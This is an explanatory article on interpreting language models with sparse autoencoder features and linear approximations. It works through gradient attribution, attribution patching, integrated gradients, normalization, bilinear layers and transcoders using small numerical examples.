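# Explaining language models with linear approximations over sparse autoencoder features

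## Sparse features and what a linear approximation is

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and computes the next word from them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on those activations to rewrite each list as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in a piece of code. Researchers use linear approximations to study what made a feature active, or what the feature then did to the model's output. The computation in between is nonlinear and involves thousands of parts at once. A linear approximation of it splits the effect into shares, one per cause, that add up to the total. The main dispute about the method is whether those shares describe the original computation or only the approximation.

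### The residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information from one token position to another. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each entry of the vector between the two matrices is a neuron. The simplest of the nonlinear functions, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A last matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for every token that might come next.

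The layers do not overwrite each other's results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer as a residual stream: at each position, the running vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers,

x = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L.

Suppose a later component responds to a direction d by computing the dot product d·x. Since x is a sum, d·x is also a sum, and each term is the exact contribution of one earlier layer. Multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one also gives a "virtual weight" that connects the two directly, however many layers lie between them.

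Attention almost fits this scheme. The output of one attention head at position i is Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j, where A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The numbers A_ij depend nonlinearly on the tokens, but if we hold them constant, the rest is matrix multiplication. The normalization step before each layer divides the vector by a measure of its size, so it is also linear if we hold the divisor constant. The remaining nonlinear parts are the MLPs, which Elhage and colleagues said they had much less success in understanding. They mostly studied models without MLPs.

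### Why single neurons are poor units

Individual neurons in an MLP are often hard to interpret because each one responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A leading explanation is superposition. In a space of D dimensions, only D directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly so, and a network can assign one concept to each. This causes interference, where the presence of one concept makes its neighbours seem slightly present as well. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually present,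 the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each was usually absent, it added others at oblique angles, because features rarely clashed and the ReLU could remove small false signals. Superposition would be useful in real transformers because many neurons share each dimension of the residual stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension in it.

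Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons respond to several features, though. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron fires for only one feature, but ln 2, about 0.7, if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even without a shortage of dimensions. They had tried training models with very few active neurons, even one at a time, and the neurons still responded to several features. They therefore decided to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

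### The sparse autoencoder

For an activation vector x, an SAE computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder. Row i of W_enc is the direction that detects feature i, and the number it yields before the ReLU is the feature's pre-activation. The second line is the decoder. Column i of W_dec is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction x̂, in proportion to its activation. There are more features than entries in x, often many times more. The error term, x − x̂, is the part of x that the features don't reconstruct. It held 1–15% of the variance in the SAEs used in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which treats it as a separate component so that the reconstruction plus the error always equals the original activation.

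Training minimizes a loss with two parts. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, it is the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖W_dec,i‖.

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes feature activations, and λ sets their relative weight. The second term multiplies each activation by ‖W_dec,i‖, the length of the feature's decoder direction. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

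SAEs differ in design and size. Bricken and colleagues subtract the decoder bias from x before encoding. Others drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Bricken and colleagues focused on 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons, while Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 of those features were active on an average token.

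In a made-up example, activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features, A, B and C, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.28, −0.96), all of length one. The encoder uses the same directions, every encoder bias is −0.5, and the decoder bias is zero. For x = (3, 2), the pre-activations are 2.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.84 − 1.92 − 0.5 = −1.58 for C. The ReLU sets C to zero, leaving two active features. The reconstruction is (2.5, 1.5), and the error term is (0.5, 0.5). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 for the error plus 0.4 for the activity, or 0.9 in total.

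The bias increases the loss on x, since without it the SAE would reconstruct x perfectly, with a loss of 0.5. But the bias reduces the loss on some other inputs, such as 1.5 units of C alone, the vector (0.42, −1.44). C's direction is slightly aligned with A's, so A gets a raw score of 0.42. With the bias, A stays inactive and the loss is 0.35; without it, A activates even though it is absent from the input, and the loss is 0.37. Training resolves such trade-offs using the average loss over a very large sample.

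### What a list of features leaves open

An SAE lists which features are active on a token and how strongly, such as feature A at 2.5 and feature B at 1.5. It does not show how the model computed A. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the training objective, which concerns only activations and does not encourage simple connections between the features of one layer and those of the next.

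The difficulty is easiest to see for an SAE on the output of an MLP. Write u_n for the input weights of neuron n and σ for the nonlinear function. The pre-activation of a feature is then

h(x) = Σ_n c_n σ(u_n·x) + constant,

where c_n is the dot product of the feature's encoder direction with the output weights of neuron n. If only two or three of the c_n were large, one could study those neurons and be done. A typical feature draws on a great many neurons, so the sum has hundreds or thousands of sizeable terms, each with its own bend at its own place. The SAE has replaced a muddled unit with a clean one, at the cost of a clean route back through the layer.

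### Derivative, Jacobian, Taylor approximation

The standard remedy is as old as calculus. A derivative is the rate at which an output changes as one input changes a little. When a function has several inputs and a single output, its derivatives form a vector, the gradient. When it has several outputs as well, they form a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. The first-order Taylor approximation uses this matrix to predict the function near a chosen point x₀:

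f(x₀ + δ) ≈ f(x₀) + J(x₀) δ.

For a linear function f(x) = Wx, the Jacobian is W at every point, and the formula is exact for any δ. For a nonlinear function, the Jacobian varies from point to point, and the approximation gets worse as δ grows.

Suppose the vector (3, 2) from the example above enters an MLP with two neurons, and a feature after it has the pre-activation

h(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4).

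At (3, 2) both neurons are active and h = 4 + 1 = 5. The gradient is (3, 1), and as long as both neurons stay active, h is exactly 3x₁ + x₂ − 6. This formula gives an attribution of the score: 9 comes from x₁, 2 from x₂, and −6 from the constants. If x₁ falls by 0.5, the formula correctly gives 3.5. A researcher might instead set x₁ to zero to test whether it matters. The formula then gives −4, but the true value is 0 because both neurons switch off before x₁ reaches zero.

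Any MLP built from ReLUs behaves like this. Its input space is divided into cells with flat walls, one for each pattern of active neurons, and inside a cell the layer is exactly linear apart from a constant. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives some idea of how far an input can move before it leaves its cell, by counting the patterns that occur in a small two-layer transformer. Among 220,738 sampled inputs, there were 67,313 different patterns in the first MLP and 145,834 in the second, so a cell in the second MLP held only about 1.5 of the inputs on average. Neighbouring cells may have similar Jacobians, in which case a linearization from one is still fairly accurate in the other, but it is unsafe to assume this without checking.

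A Jacobian can relate features as well as raw activations. Farnik and colleagues place one SAE before an MLP and one after it, and treat the mapping from the first SAE's features to the second's as a single function. Entry (i, j) of its Jacobian is the rate at which output feature i changes with input feature j. With about 32,000 features on each side, the matrix has roughly a billion entries for every token, but only the active features matter, so with 32 active on each side, 1,024 entries remain.

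### Three ways to get a linear map

The first way is to take the gradient at one input. *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023) starts from the linear case. If a layer computes Wx, the score of its output along a direction n equals the dot product of x with Wᵀn, so Wᵀn is the matching direction on the input side. For an MLP, the paper uses the gradient at a chosen input instead of Wᵀn. The result is correct for small changes around that input, and a different input can give a different direction.

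One can instead fit a single linear map to many inputs. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) does this with 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. It records an MLP's inputs and outputs, then uses regularized least squares to find the matrix W and vector b for which Wx + b best approximates the outputs overall. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives least-squares fits by formula, including fits with quadratic and higher terms. A fitted map holds across inputs, which a gradient does not, but it is an average and may not describe any actual input. For example, if the inputs to a single ReLU are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best straight line is 0.5x + 0.25, which accounts for 80% of the variance in the output. The line's slope is 0.5, although the ReLU's own slope is always 0 or 1.

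The remaining option is to replace the MLP with a transcoder, a wider, sparse layer trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. Its only nonlinearity is at each feature's threshold. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) hold constant the attention patterns and normalization divisors from a single prompt. Each feature's pre-activation is then an exact weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, plus contributions from token embeddings and error terms. An attribution graph shows these sums. The approximation comes from replacing the MLP with a trained transcoder and from holding the attention patterns and divisors constant.

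These tools appeared within a year and a half. Bricken and colleagues published their SAE study of a one-layer language model in October 2023, and Dunefsky and Cohan's gradient method followed in December. Marks and colleagues connected SAE features into circuits in March 2024. In May, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) put SAEs on every module that adds to the residual stream, and in June *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced the substitute layer. Attribution graphs followed in March 2025.

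### Linear representation is not linear computation

Discussions of this work often confuse two claims with similar names. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, from which Templeton and colleagues start. It says that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, and several concepts at once as the sum of their directions. The second is that the model computes one concept from others by something close to a weighted sum. SAEs rely on the first claim, while linear attribution through an MLP relies on the second, at least near the input being explained.

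A model can represent features linearly without computing them linearly. Elhage and colleagues note in their work on superposition that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activation vector is linear. For example, a layer might compute the absolute value of a number and store it along its own direction. The representation is linear, but the computation has slope 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. A gradient taken at one input is correct for inputs on the same side of zero and wrong for inputs on the other side. A straight line fitted to inputs spread evenly around zero has slope 0 and misses the dependence completely. A substitute layer with the two features ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) reproduces the function exactly. So good SAE features are not evidence that a linear account of their causes will hold, and that claim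 needs separate evidence.

### Two senses of "faithful"

Evidence of what, though? Researchers call an explanation faithful in two rather different senses. When Marks and colleagues measure the faithfulness of a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and ask how much of the model's performance survives. If m is the performance score, the measure is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

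with 1 as the ideal. This is a behavioural match: it compares outputs. Ameisen and colleagues speak of mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that the substitute reach its output by the same steps as the original.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms: many procedures can sort a list, and you can't tell from the sorted list which one ran. He also thinks the field took on this problem largely without noticing. An SAE only has to describe what an activation contains, so it isn't misleading if its features are clean and reconstruct the activation well. A transcoder stands in for a computation. It can have clean features and low error on ordinary text but still compute its output differently from the model, so its output may differ from the model's on unusual inputs, where one would most like to trust the explanation.

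For the prompt under study, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up whatever the features miss, so the substitute model's output equals the original's by construction. They note that this match does not guarantee a shared mechanism, and compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with its function at one point but may diverge from it further away. To test for a shared mechanism, they perturb both models in the same way and check whether they respond alike. Training may also push a substitute towards a different mechanism. In a Boolean toy model with known steps, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports substitutes that match the behaviour but replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps.

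## Gradient approximations of sparse features

A gradient is computed from the model's own weights, so unlike a transcoder, it requires no separately trained network. But it is reliable only for small changes around one input. Researchers are usually interested in larger changes, such as deleting a feature or swapping a word, and most problems with gradients come from using them for these larger changes.

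A made-up feature for the phrase "New York" shows both sides. Let x₁ be 1 if the current token is "York" and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the previous token is "New" and 0 otherwise. The MLP has a single neuron, which the feature reads with weight 1, so the feature's pre-activation is

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

This ReLU is part of the neuron, not the SAE. The score h is 0.5 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so the neuron acts as an AND gate.

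### Carrying a feature back through an MLP

In an SAE trained on the output of an MLP, a feature with encoder row w has pre-activation w·MLP(x) plus a bias, where x is the residual stream vector that enters the MLP. The vector w is a direction in the MLP's output space. The aim is to find a direction v in its input space such that v·x rises and falls with the pre-activation.

Dunefsky and Cohan's method of taking the gradient at a chosen input carries over directly. In the notation of the previous section, w·MLP(x) is Σ_n c_n σ(u_n·x) plus a constant, so its gradient at an input x₀ is

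v = Σ_n c_n σ′(u_n·x₀) u_n.

Each neuron adds its input direction u_n to the sum, multiplied by c_n, the weight with which the feature reads it, and by the slope of the nonlinear function at x₀. For a ReLU the slope is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't, so v is a weighted sum over the active neurons only. A computation spread over thousands of neurons has become one vector in the residual stream, and near x₀

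h(x) ≈ v·x + k, where k = h(x₀) − v·x₀.

The constant k makes the formula exact at x₀. It cancels when one compares two inputs, but it matters when one divides a score into shares.

The approximation uses the gradient of the feature's pre-activation. The SAE's ReLU would make the gradient of the activation zero wherever the feature is inactive, so inputs that almost trigger the feature would look the same as inputs unrelated to it.

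For the phrase "New York", the input is (1, 1) and the neuron is active. The gradient is v = (1, 1), the constant is −1.5, and the formula gives 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is correct.

### What one can read from the vector

Like any dot product with the residual stream, v·x is a sum with one share for each earlier component.

The simplest component is the embedding of the current token, and its share is its dot product with v. Multiplying v by the whole embedding matrix, which is called de-embedding, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that are not in the text. In the example, "York" scores 1 and all other tokens score 0. In a real model, the highest-scoring tokens may include some that nobody would have thought to try. A researcher can check each of them by running the model on it. This check is necessary because the scores come from one input, and substituting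 a different token is a large change to that input.

Attention heads need one more step. A head adds Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j to the stream at position i, so its share of the score is

Σ_j A_ij v·(W_O W_V x_j) = Σ_j A_ij v_head·x_j, where v_head = (W_O W_V)ᵀ v.

Each term is the contribution of one source token through one head. Suppose a head in the example puts 80% of its attention on the previous token, and its value-output matrix W_O W_V turns "New" into 1.25 units of x₂. "New" then contributes 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 through this head. De-embedding v_head gives "New" a score of 1.25, and more generally shows which tokens would raise the feature if the head attended to them. It does not explain why the head attends to the previous token, because the approximation takes the attention pattern A_ij from the input and holds it fixed. Explaining the pattern requires a separate study of the weights that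 produce it.

With an SAE on an earlier layer, we can divide the score more finely, among individual features. If d_k is the decoder direction of an earlier feature k, then v·d_k is the virtual weight from that feature to the later one. The earlier feature's share of the score is its activation times this weight. The matrix product W_decᵀ v gives the virtual weights of all earlier features at once.

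In the previous section's example, an SAE described the vector (3, 2) with feature A at 2.5, feature B at 1.5 and an error term of (0.5, 0.5), and a two-neuron MLP had the gradient (3, 1). The virtual weights are 3 for A, 1 for B and 0.84 − 0.96 = −0.12 for the inactive feature C. So A contributes 7.5, B 1.5 and the error term 2. Adding the constant of −6 gives 5, the correct score. Feature C contributes nothing because it is inactive, but the linear approximation predicts that activating it would lower the score slightly.

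A virtual weight that passes through an MLP can vary with the input, because v depends on which neurons were active at x₀. Averaging v over many inputs on which the feature is active gives a single vector per feature. This average is useful if the gradients at different inputs point in similar directions, which has to be measured.

Repeating the procedure extends the analysis to earlier layers. After finding v at the input of a late MLP, one differentiates v·MLP(x) for an earlier MLP, then de-embeds the resulting gradient or compares it with the features of a still earlier layer. The number of possible routes doubles with each MLP, since a route can either pass through it or bypass it. Twelve MLPs therefore give 4,096 routes, not counting those through attention heads.

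This method depends on a good choice of x₀. If the text is "New car", the input is (0, 1), the neuron is inactive, and v is the zero vector. De-embedding then gives every token a score of zero, including "York", the one token that would activate the feature. It is therefore best to take the gradient where the feature is strongly active.

### Attribution patching

The same calculus applies to the other half of the problem, what a feature does to the model's output. The direct test is activation patching: run the model on a "clean" input, replace one internal activation with its value from a different input, and see how the output changes. An example from Marks and colleagues uses the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". For an activation a, the effect of the patch is

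m(clean run with a set to a_patch) − m(clean run).

Each activation needs its own run of the model, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of components. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a cheaper estimate. If everything else in the clean run stays fixed, m is a function of a alone, and its first-order Taylor approximation around a_clean gives

effect ≈ (a_patch − a_clean)·∇_a m.

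A forward pass on each of the two inputs gives both values of every activation. A single backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, gives ∇_a m for every activation. After these three passes, each estimate takes one subtraction and one dot product.

For an SAE feature, a is the feature's activation f, which is a single number. By the chain rule, the gradient of the metric m with respect to f is d·∇_x m, where d is the feature's decoder direction and x is the model's activation vector at the SAE's layer. The estimate is therefore (f_patch − f_clean)(d·∇_x m). If m is the score of a later feature rather than the model's output, d·∇_x m is the total first-order influence of the earlier feature on the later one, along every path between them. When only one MLP lies between them, this is the virtual weight described above.

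Without a second input, one can estimate the effect of deleting the feature by setting f_patch to zero. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, defend this choice for SAE features, though not for neurons. Zero is an arbitrary value for a neuron, but an SAE feature is nonzero only when it contributes to the activation's difference from its average.

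Nanda estimated how much compute the gradient method saves in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient method takes about as much compute as four forward passes, counting a backward pass as two, so it uses about 30,000 times less. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and divide up only those that matter.

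SAE features make the problem worse because there are so many of them. Marks and colleagues used 19 SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. On average, about 1,900 features are active per token across all the SAEs. Deleting each one separately in a twenty-token sentence would take about 37,000 forward passes, whereas the gradient estimates for all of them take one forward and one backward pass.

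Nanda's original version patches in the opposite direction. It starts from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the key detail, and estimates how much each activation from the clean prompt would restore the right answer. In the "New York" example, exact patching gives an effect of the same size in both directions. Adding "York" to (0, 1) raises h by 0.5, and removing it from (1, 1) lowers h by 0.5. The gradient estimate, however, depends heavily on the direction. At (1, 1), the gradient with respect to x₁ is 1, which predicts that removing "York" lowers h by 1, twice the true value. At (0, 1), the gradient is 0, which predicts that adding "York" has no effect.

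Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates and then checking them by real patching. An overestimate leads to little more than a wasted check, but an important component is missed if its estimate is near zero. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two classes of failure in attribution patching that produce significant false negatives of this kind.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

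The gradient at (0, 1) fails because it describes only the start of the step. Halfway along, x₁ reaches 0.5, the neuron switches on, and the slope becomes 1. Integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining a network's predictions in terms of its inputs, takes the whole step into account. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in m as a moves in a straight line from a_clean to a_patch is exactly

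(a_patch − a_clean)·∫₀¹ ∇_a m(a_clean + t(a_patch − a_clean)) dt.

In the example, the slope is 0 for the first half of the step and 1 for the second, so the integral is 0.5, the true effect.

A computer has to replace the integral with an average over a few points. Marks and colleagues use ten, and adopted this version because the plain gradient underestimated effects in the earliest layers. (Their printed formula omits the division by the number of points, which Hanna and Mueller include.) Averaging over ten points leaves a small error. With Marks and colleagues' spacing, the estimate is 0.5 for adding "York" but −0.4 for removing it, because the set of points includes only one end of the step and another point falls exactly on the threshold.

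The method also takes more compute. Each point on the line requires setting the activation to an intermediate value and running the model forward and backward again. Features in the same layer can use the same runs because none of them affects the others. Later layers need separate runs because their feature values would change as the earlier ones changed. The compute therefore grows with the number of points and the depth of the model, but not with the number of features. The 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M require at most 190 forward and backward passes.

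Sharing the runs also changes what the attributions measure, since all the features in a layer then move together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both go from 1 to 0 along the diagonal. The neuron is active only for the first quarter of the path, so each feature gets a share of 0.25, and the shares add up to the score's total drop of 0.5. But removing either feature alone also lowers the score by 0.5. Integrated gradients over a whole layer thus divide a joint effect among the features, and a feature's share differs from the effect of patching it alone unless the features act independently.

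### The error term as a node

To keep the SAE's error term in the account, Marks and colleagues rewrite the activation during the forward pass as

x = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + ε,

where b is the decoder bias and ε the error term. This leaves the model's output unchanged, but the features and the error term are now variables in the computation, and the backward pass gives a gradient for each of them.

Computing ε as x − x̂, where x̂ is the reconstruction, makes every feature's gradient zero. When a feature changes, x̂ and ε change by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum stays the same. Marks and colleagues therefore treat ε as a constant in the backward pass. This blocks part of the gradient to earlier layers, because a change in an earlier layer would alter ε. So they copy the gradient from the point after the SAE directly to the point before it, which restores the value it would have had without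 the SAE.

The error term gets an estimate like any other node, (ε_patch − ε_clean)·∇_x m. This estimate and those for the features sum to exactly (x_patch − x_clean)·∇_x m, the first-order effect of patching the whole activation. An imperfect SAE therefore leaves the total estimated effect unchanged but moves some of it into the error term, which nobody can interpret and which is treated as a single node even though it has as many entries as the residual stream (512 in Pythia-70M).

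To build a circuit, Marks and colleagues keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold and then estimate the connections between them. Syed, Rager and Conmy had already applied the linear approximation to connections in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, again using two forward passes and one backward pass. For an earlier node a and a later node b, the estimate is the product of the change in a, the derivative of b with respect to a, and the derivative of the metric with respect to b. When a also influences b through a node in between, Marks and colleagues subtract the product of the derivatives along that path, so that the estimate includes only a's direct influence on b. They keep positions separate when the sentences share a template. Otherwise, they sum a feature's effects over all positions in a text and then average over texts.

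### Where the approximation goes wrong

The table compares the true change in h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) with the two estimates. The last column uses the exact integral along a straight line from start to finish.

| Start | Change | True effect on h | Gradient at the start | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | remove x₁ | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | remove x₂ | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
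| (1, 1) | remove both | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | add x₁ | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| (0, 0) | add x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | add both | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The errors in the gradient column come from the threshold, as with the two-neuron MLP in the previous section. Once the neuron switches off, h stops falling but the linear approximation continues downwards, so the gradient overestimates the change for active features. For inactive features, the approximation is flat, so it misses any change that occurs once the threshold is crossed.

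Many models replace the ReLU with a smooth function, whose slope changes gradually. The error of a first-order approximation is then about half the second derivative times the square of the step, so doubling the step roughly quadruples the error. For example, h = x² has slope 2 at x = 1, so the gradient predicts that setting x to zero lowers h by 2, when it actually lowers h by 1. Curvature matters less for a component that makes up a small part of the activation, which fits Nanda's experience that the approximation is decent for the outputs of single attention heads and poor for a whole residual stream.

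Integrating the gradient handles thresholds and curvature, but not interactions between features. At (1, 1), removing either x₁ or x₂ lowers h from 0.5 to 0, because both features are necessary. These single effects sum to 1.0, but removing both features can't lower h by more than 0.5. The single effects are exact, so the mismatch isn't an approximation error. Redundant causes produce the opposite pattern. If the score were the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂, removing either feature from (1, 1) would change nothing, while removing both would lower the score by 1. In either case, a list with one number per feature can't represent both the single effects and the joint effect.

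The errors also accumulate across layers. Suppose the neuron's output h feeds a second neuron, g = ReLU(h − 0.2). At (1, 1), g is 0.3 and both neurons are active, so the chain rule gives a slope of 1 × 1 = 1 with respect to x₁. The gradient predicts that removing x₁ lowers g by 1, but g falls by only 0.3. The estimate was twice the true effect after one layer and is more than three times the true effect after two. A single inactive neuron has the reverse effect, because its zero slope makes the gradient along the whole path zero. Errors at different layers can also cancel, so the net error is hard to predict without a test.

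Nanda points out that estimates can be added across heads in the same layer, but not across heads in different layers. The estimates for all the heads in layer 7 sum to the estimate for that attention layer. But adding the estimates for a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 would count some of the earlier head's influence twice, because the earlier head acts partly through the later one.

### Normalization

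So far the derivation has ignored the normalization step before each MLP. Its essential part divides the vector by its length r = ‖x‖. Write n = x/r for the result. If x changes by a small amount dx, the length changes by n·dx, and the quotient rule gives

dn = (dx − n(n·dx)) / r.

The term n(n·dx) is the part of dx parallel to x, so the formula subtracts that part and divides the rest by r. The parallel part has no effect because making x slightly longer without turning it leaves x/r unchanged. So if v is a feature's direction just after the normalization, its direction just before is (v − n(n·v))/r. Differentiating through the normalization removes the component of v parallel to the residual stream.

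The deleted component is sometimes the one that matters most. Let x = (3, 4), so that r = 5 and n = (0.6, 0.8), and let v also be (0.6, 0.8). The feature's score v·n is 1, the maximum for a unit vector, but its gradient with respect to x is zero. If one component wrote (3, 0) to the stream and another wrote (0, 4), both get a share of zero, although together they produce the whole score. Less extreme cases have the same defect, because the gradient is perpendicular to x for any v, so the shares of all the components always sum to zero, however large the score.

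The usual remedy is to freeze the divisor, treating r as the constant 5. The step is then linear, and the direction before it is v/r. The two components get shares of 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to the score of 1.

Freezing assumes that the length of the stream would stay the same if a component changed. If (3, 0) is actually removed, the stream becomes (0, 4), normalization rescales it to (0, 1), and the score is 0.8. The score therefore falls by 0.2, while the frozen estimate is 0.36. Removing (0, 4) lowers the score by 0.4, while the frozen estimate is 0.64. Both estimates are too high because they ignore that the remaining component is divided by a smaller length and so becomes larger. The assumption is safer when each component is a small part of a large stream, since removing it then barely changes the length. Errors are likely to be larger in a small model, where the embedding of one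 token may be a large part of the stream.

Which version to use depends on the purpose. The full derivative describes how a small nudge would affect the model, including the divisor, while the frozen one describes how the current score is made up at the current scale. They are nearly equal when v is almost perpendicular to x, because the full derivative then removes little.

### Bilinear layers and the missing pairs

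In an ordinary MLP, it is hard to see everything that a first-order approximation leaves out, because ReLUs and similar smooth functions can make any number of features interact at once. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2025) studies bilinear layers, which have only pairwise interactions. The MLPs in many current models are gated linear units, which multiply two linear functions of the input after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer omits the nonlinear function, so each hidden unit *a* computes the product (p_a·x)(q_a·x).

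If a feature reads hidden unit a with weight c_a, its score is

h(x) = Σ_a c_a (p_a·x)(q_a·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ_a c_a p_a q_aᵀ.

One can replace Q with the average of Q and its transpose, because the order of the two factors in a product doesn't matter. Writing x as a sum of SAE features, Σ_k f_k d_k, then gives

h = Σ_k Σ_l f_k f_l (d_kᵀ Q d_l),

apart from terms that involve the SAE's bias and error. The number d_kᵀ Q d_l is the strength with which features k and l act together. It comes from the weights alone and is the same for every input, unlike a virtual weight through an ordinary MLP.

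The formula for a change δ from an input x₀ is also exact:

h(x₀ + δ) = h(x₀) + 2x₀ᵀQδ + δᵀQδ.

The gradient gives the middle term, which contains the interactions between the changed features and the features at x₀. A linear approximation omits the last term, which contains the interactions of the changed features with one another and with themselves.

The bilinear version of the "New York" feature is h = x₁x₂. At (1, 1) its gradient is (1, 1), which correctly predicts that removing either word lowers h by 1. At (0, 1) the gradient with respect to x₁ is also 1, which correctly predicts the effect of adding "York", so this version doesn't have the threshold problem. But at (1, 1) the gradient predicts that removing both words changes h by −2, while the true change is −1. The difference is the omitted term δᵀQδ, which is +1. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so the omitted term is the whole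 effect.

Pearce and colleagues found an AND gate of this kind in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple children's stories. One output feature is active on negations such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that promote negative words. Inputs of the same kind interact only weakly, so the output feature needs both kinds.

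They also simplify the matrix Q by splitting it into eigenvectors, perpendicular directions r_i for which h is a weighted sum of squares, Σ_i λ_i (r_i·x)². For the toy feature, this is x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The two squares cancel if only one word is present, and only the first remains if both are. The negation feature has much the same structure, with one large positive eigenvalue of 0.62 and one large negative eigenvalue of −0.66. A sentiment feature alone excites both directions about equally, and adding a negation makes one response stronger than the other. Together, the two directions predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, and somewhat better where the activation is large. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit, but two eigenvectors were also enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most features in three bilinear models, measured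 on inputs where the feature was active.

They argue on this basis that gradient-based circuits offer only weak guarantees on new inputs, because they describe the layer around the inputs that produced them. The omitted term δᵀQδ supports this. Their own method still depends partly on data, since the SAE features come from a sample of text, and an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning. The method also requires bilinear layers, so it can't be applied to an existing model with a different kind of MLP. Models with bilinear layers reached the same loss as conventional ones for equal training time and a marginally worse loss for equal data.

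An exact explanation is also longer. Thirty active features have 30 first-order shares but 465 pairwise terms, counting each feature's interaction with itself. After two bilinear layers in a row, the score depends on products of up to four features.

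## Replacement models that are linear on one input

The bilinear analysis requires bilinear layers. For a model with ordinary MLPs, researchers can train a substitute for each MLP and explain that instead. If the substitute's features affect one another linearly, the explanation needs no derivative of the MLP.

### The transcoder

The substitute in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* takes the vector x that enters an MLP and computes

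z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec.

Training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i(x).

These are the equations of an SAE, except that the target is the MLP's output. Each feature i therefore has an encoder direction e_i (row i of W_enc) at the MLP's input and a decoder direction d_i (column i of W_dec) at its output. The encoder direction replaces the gradient v from the previous section, but it is the same for every text.

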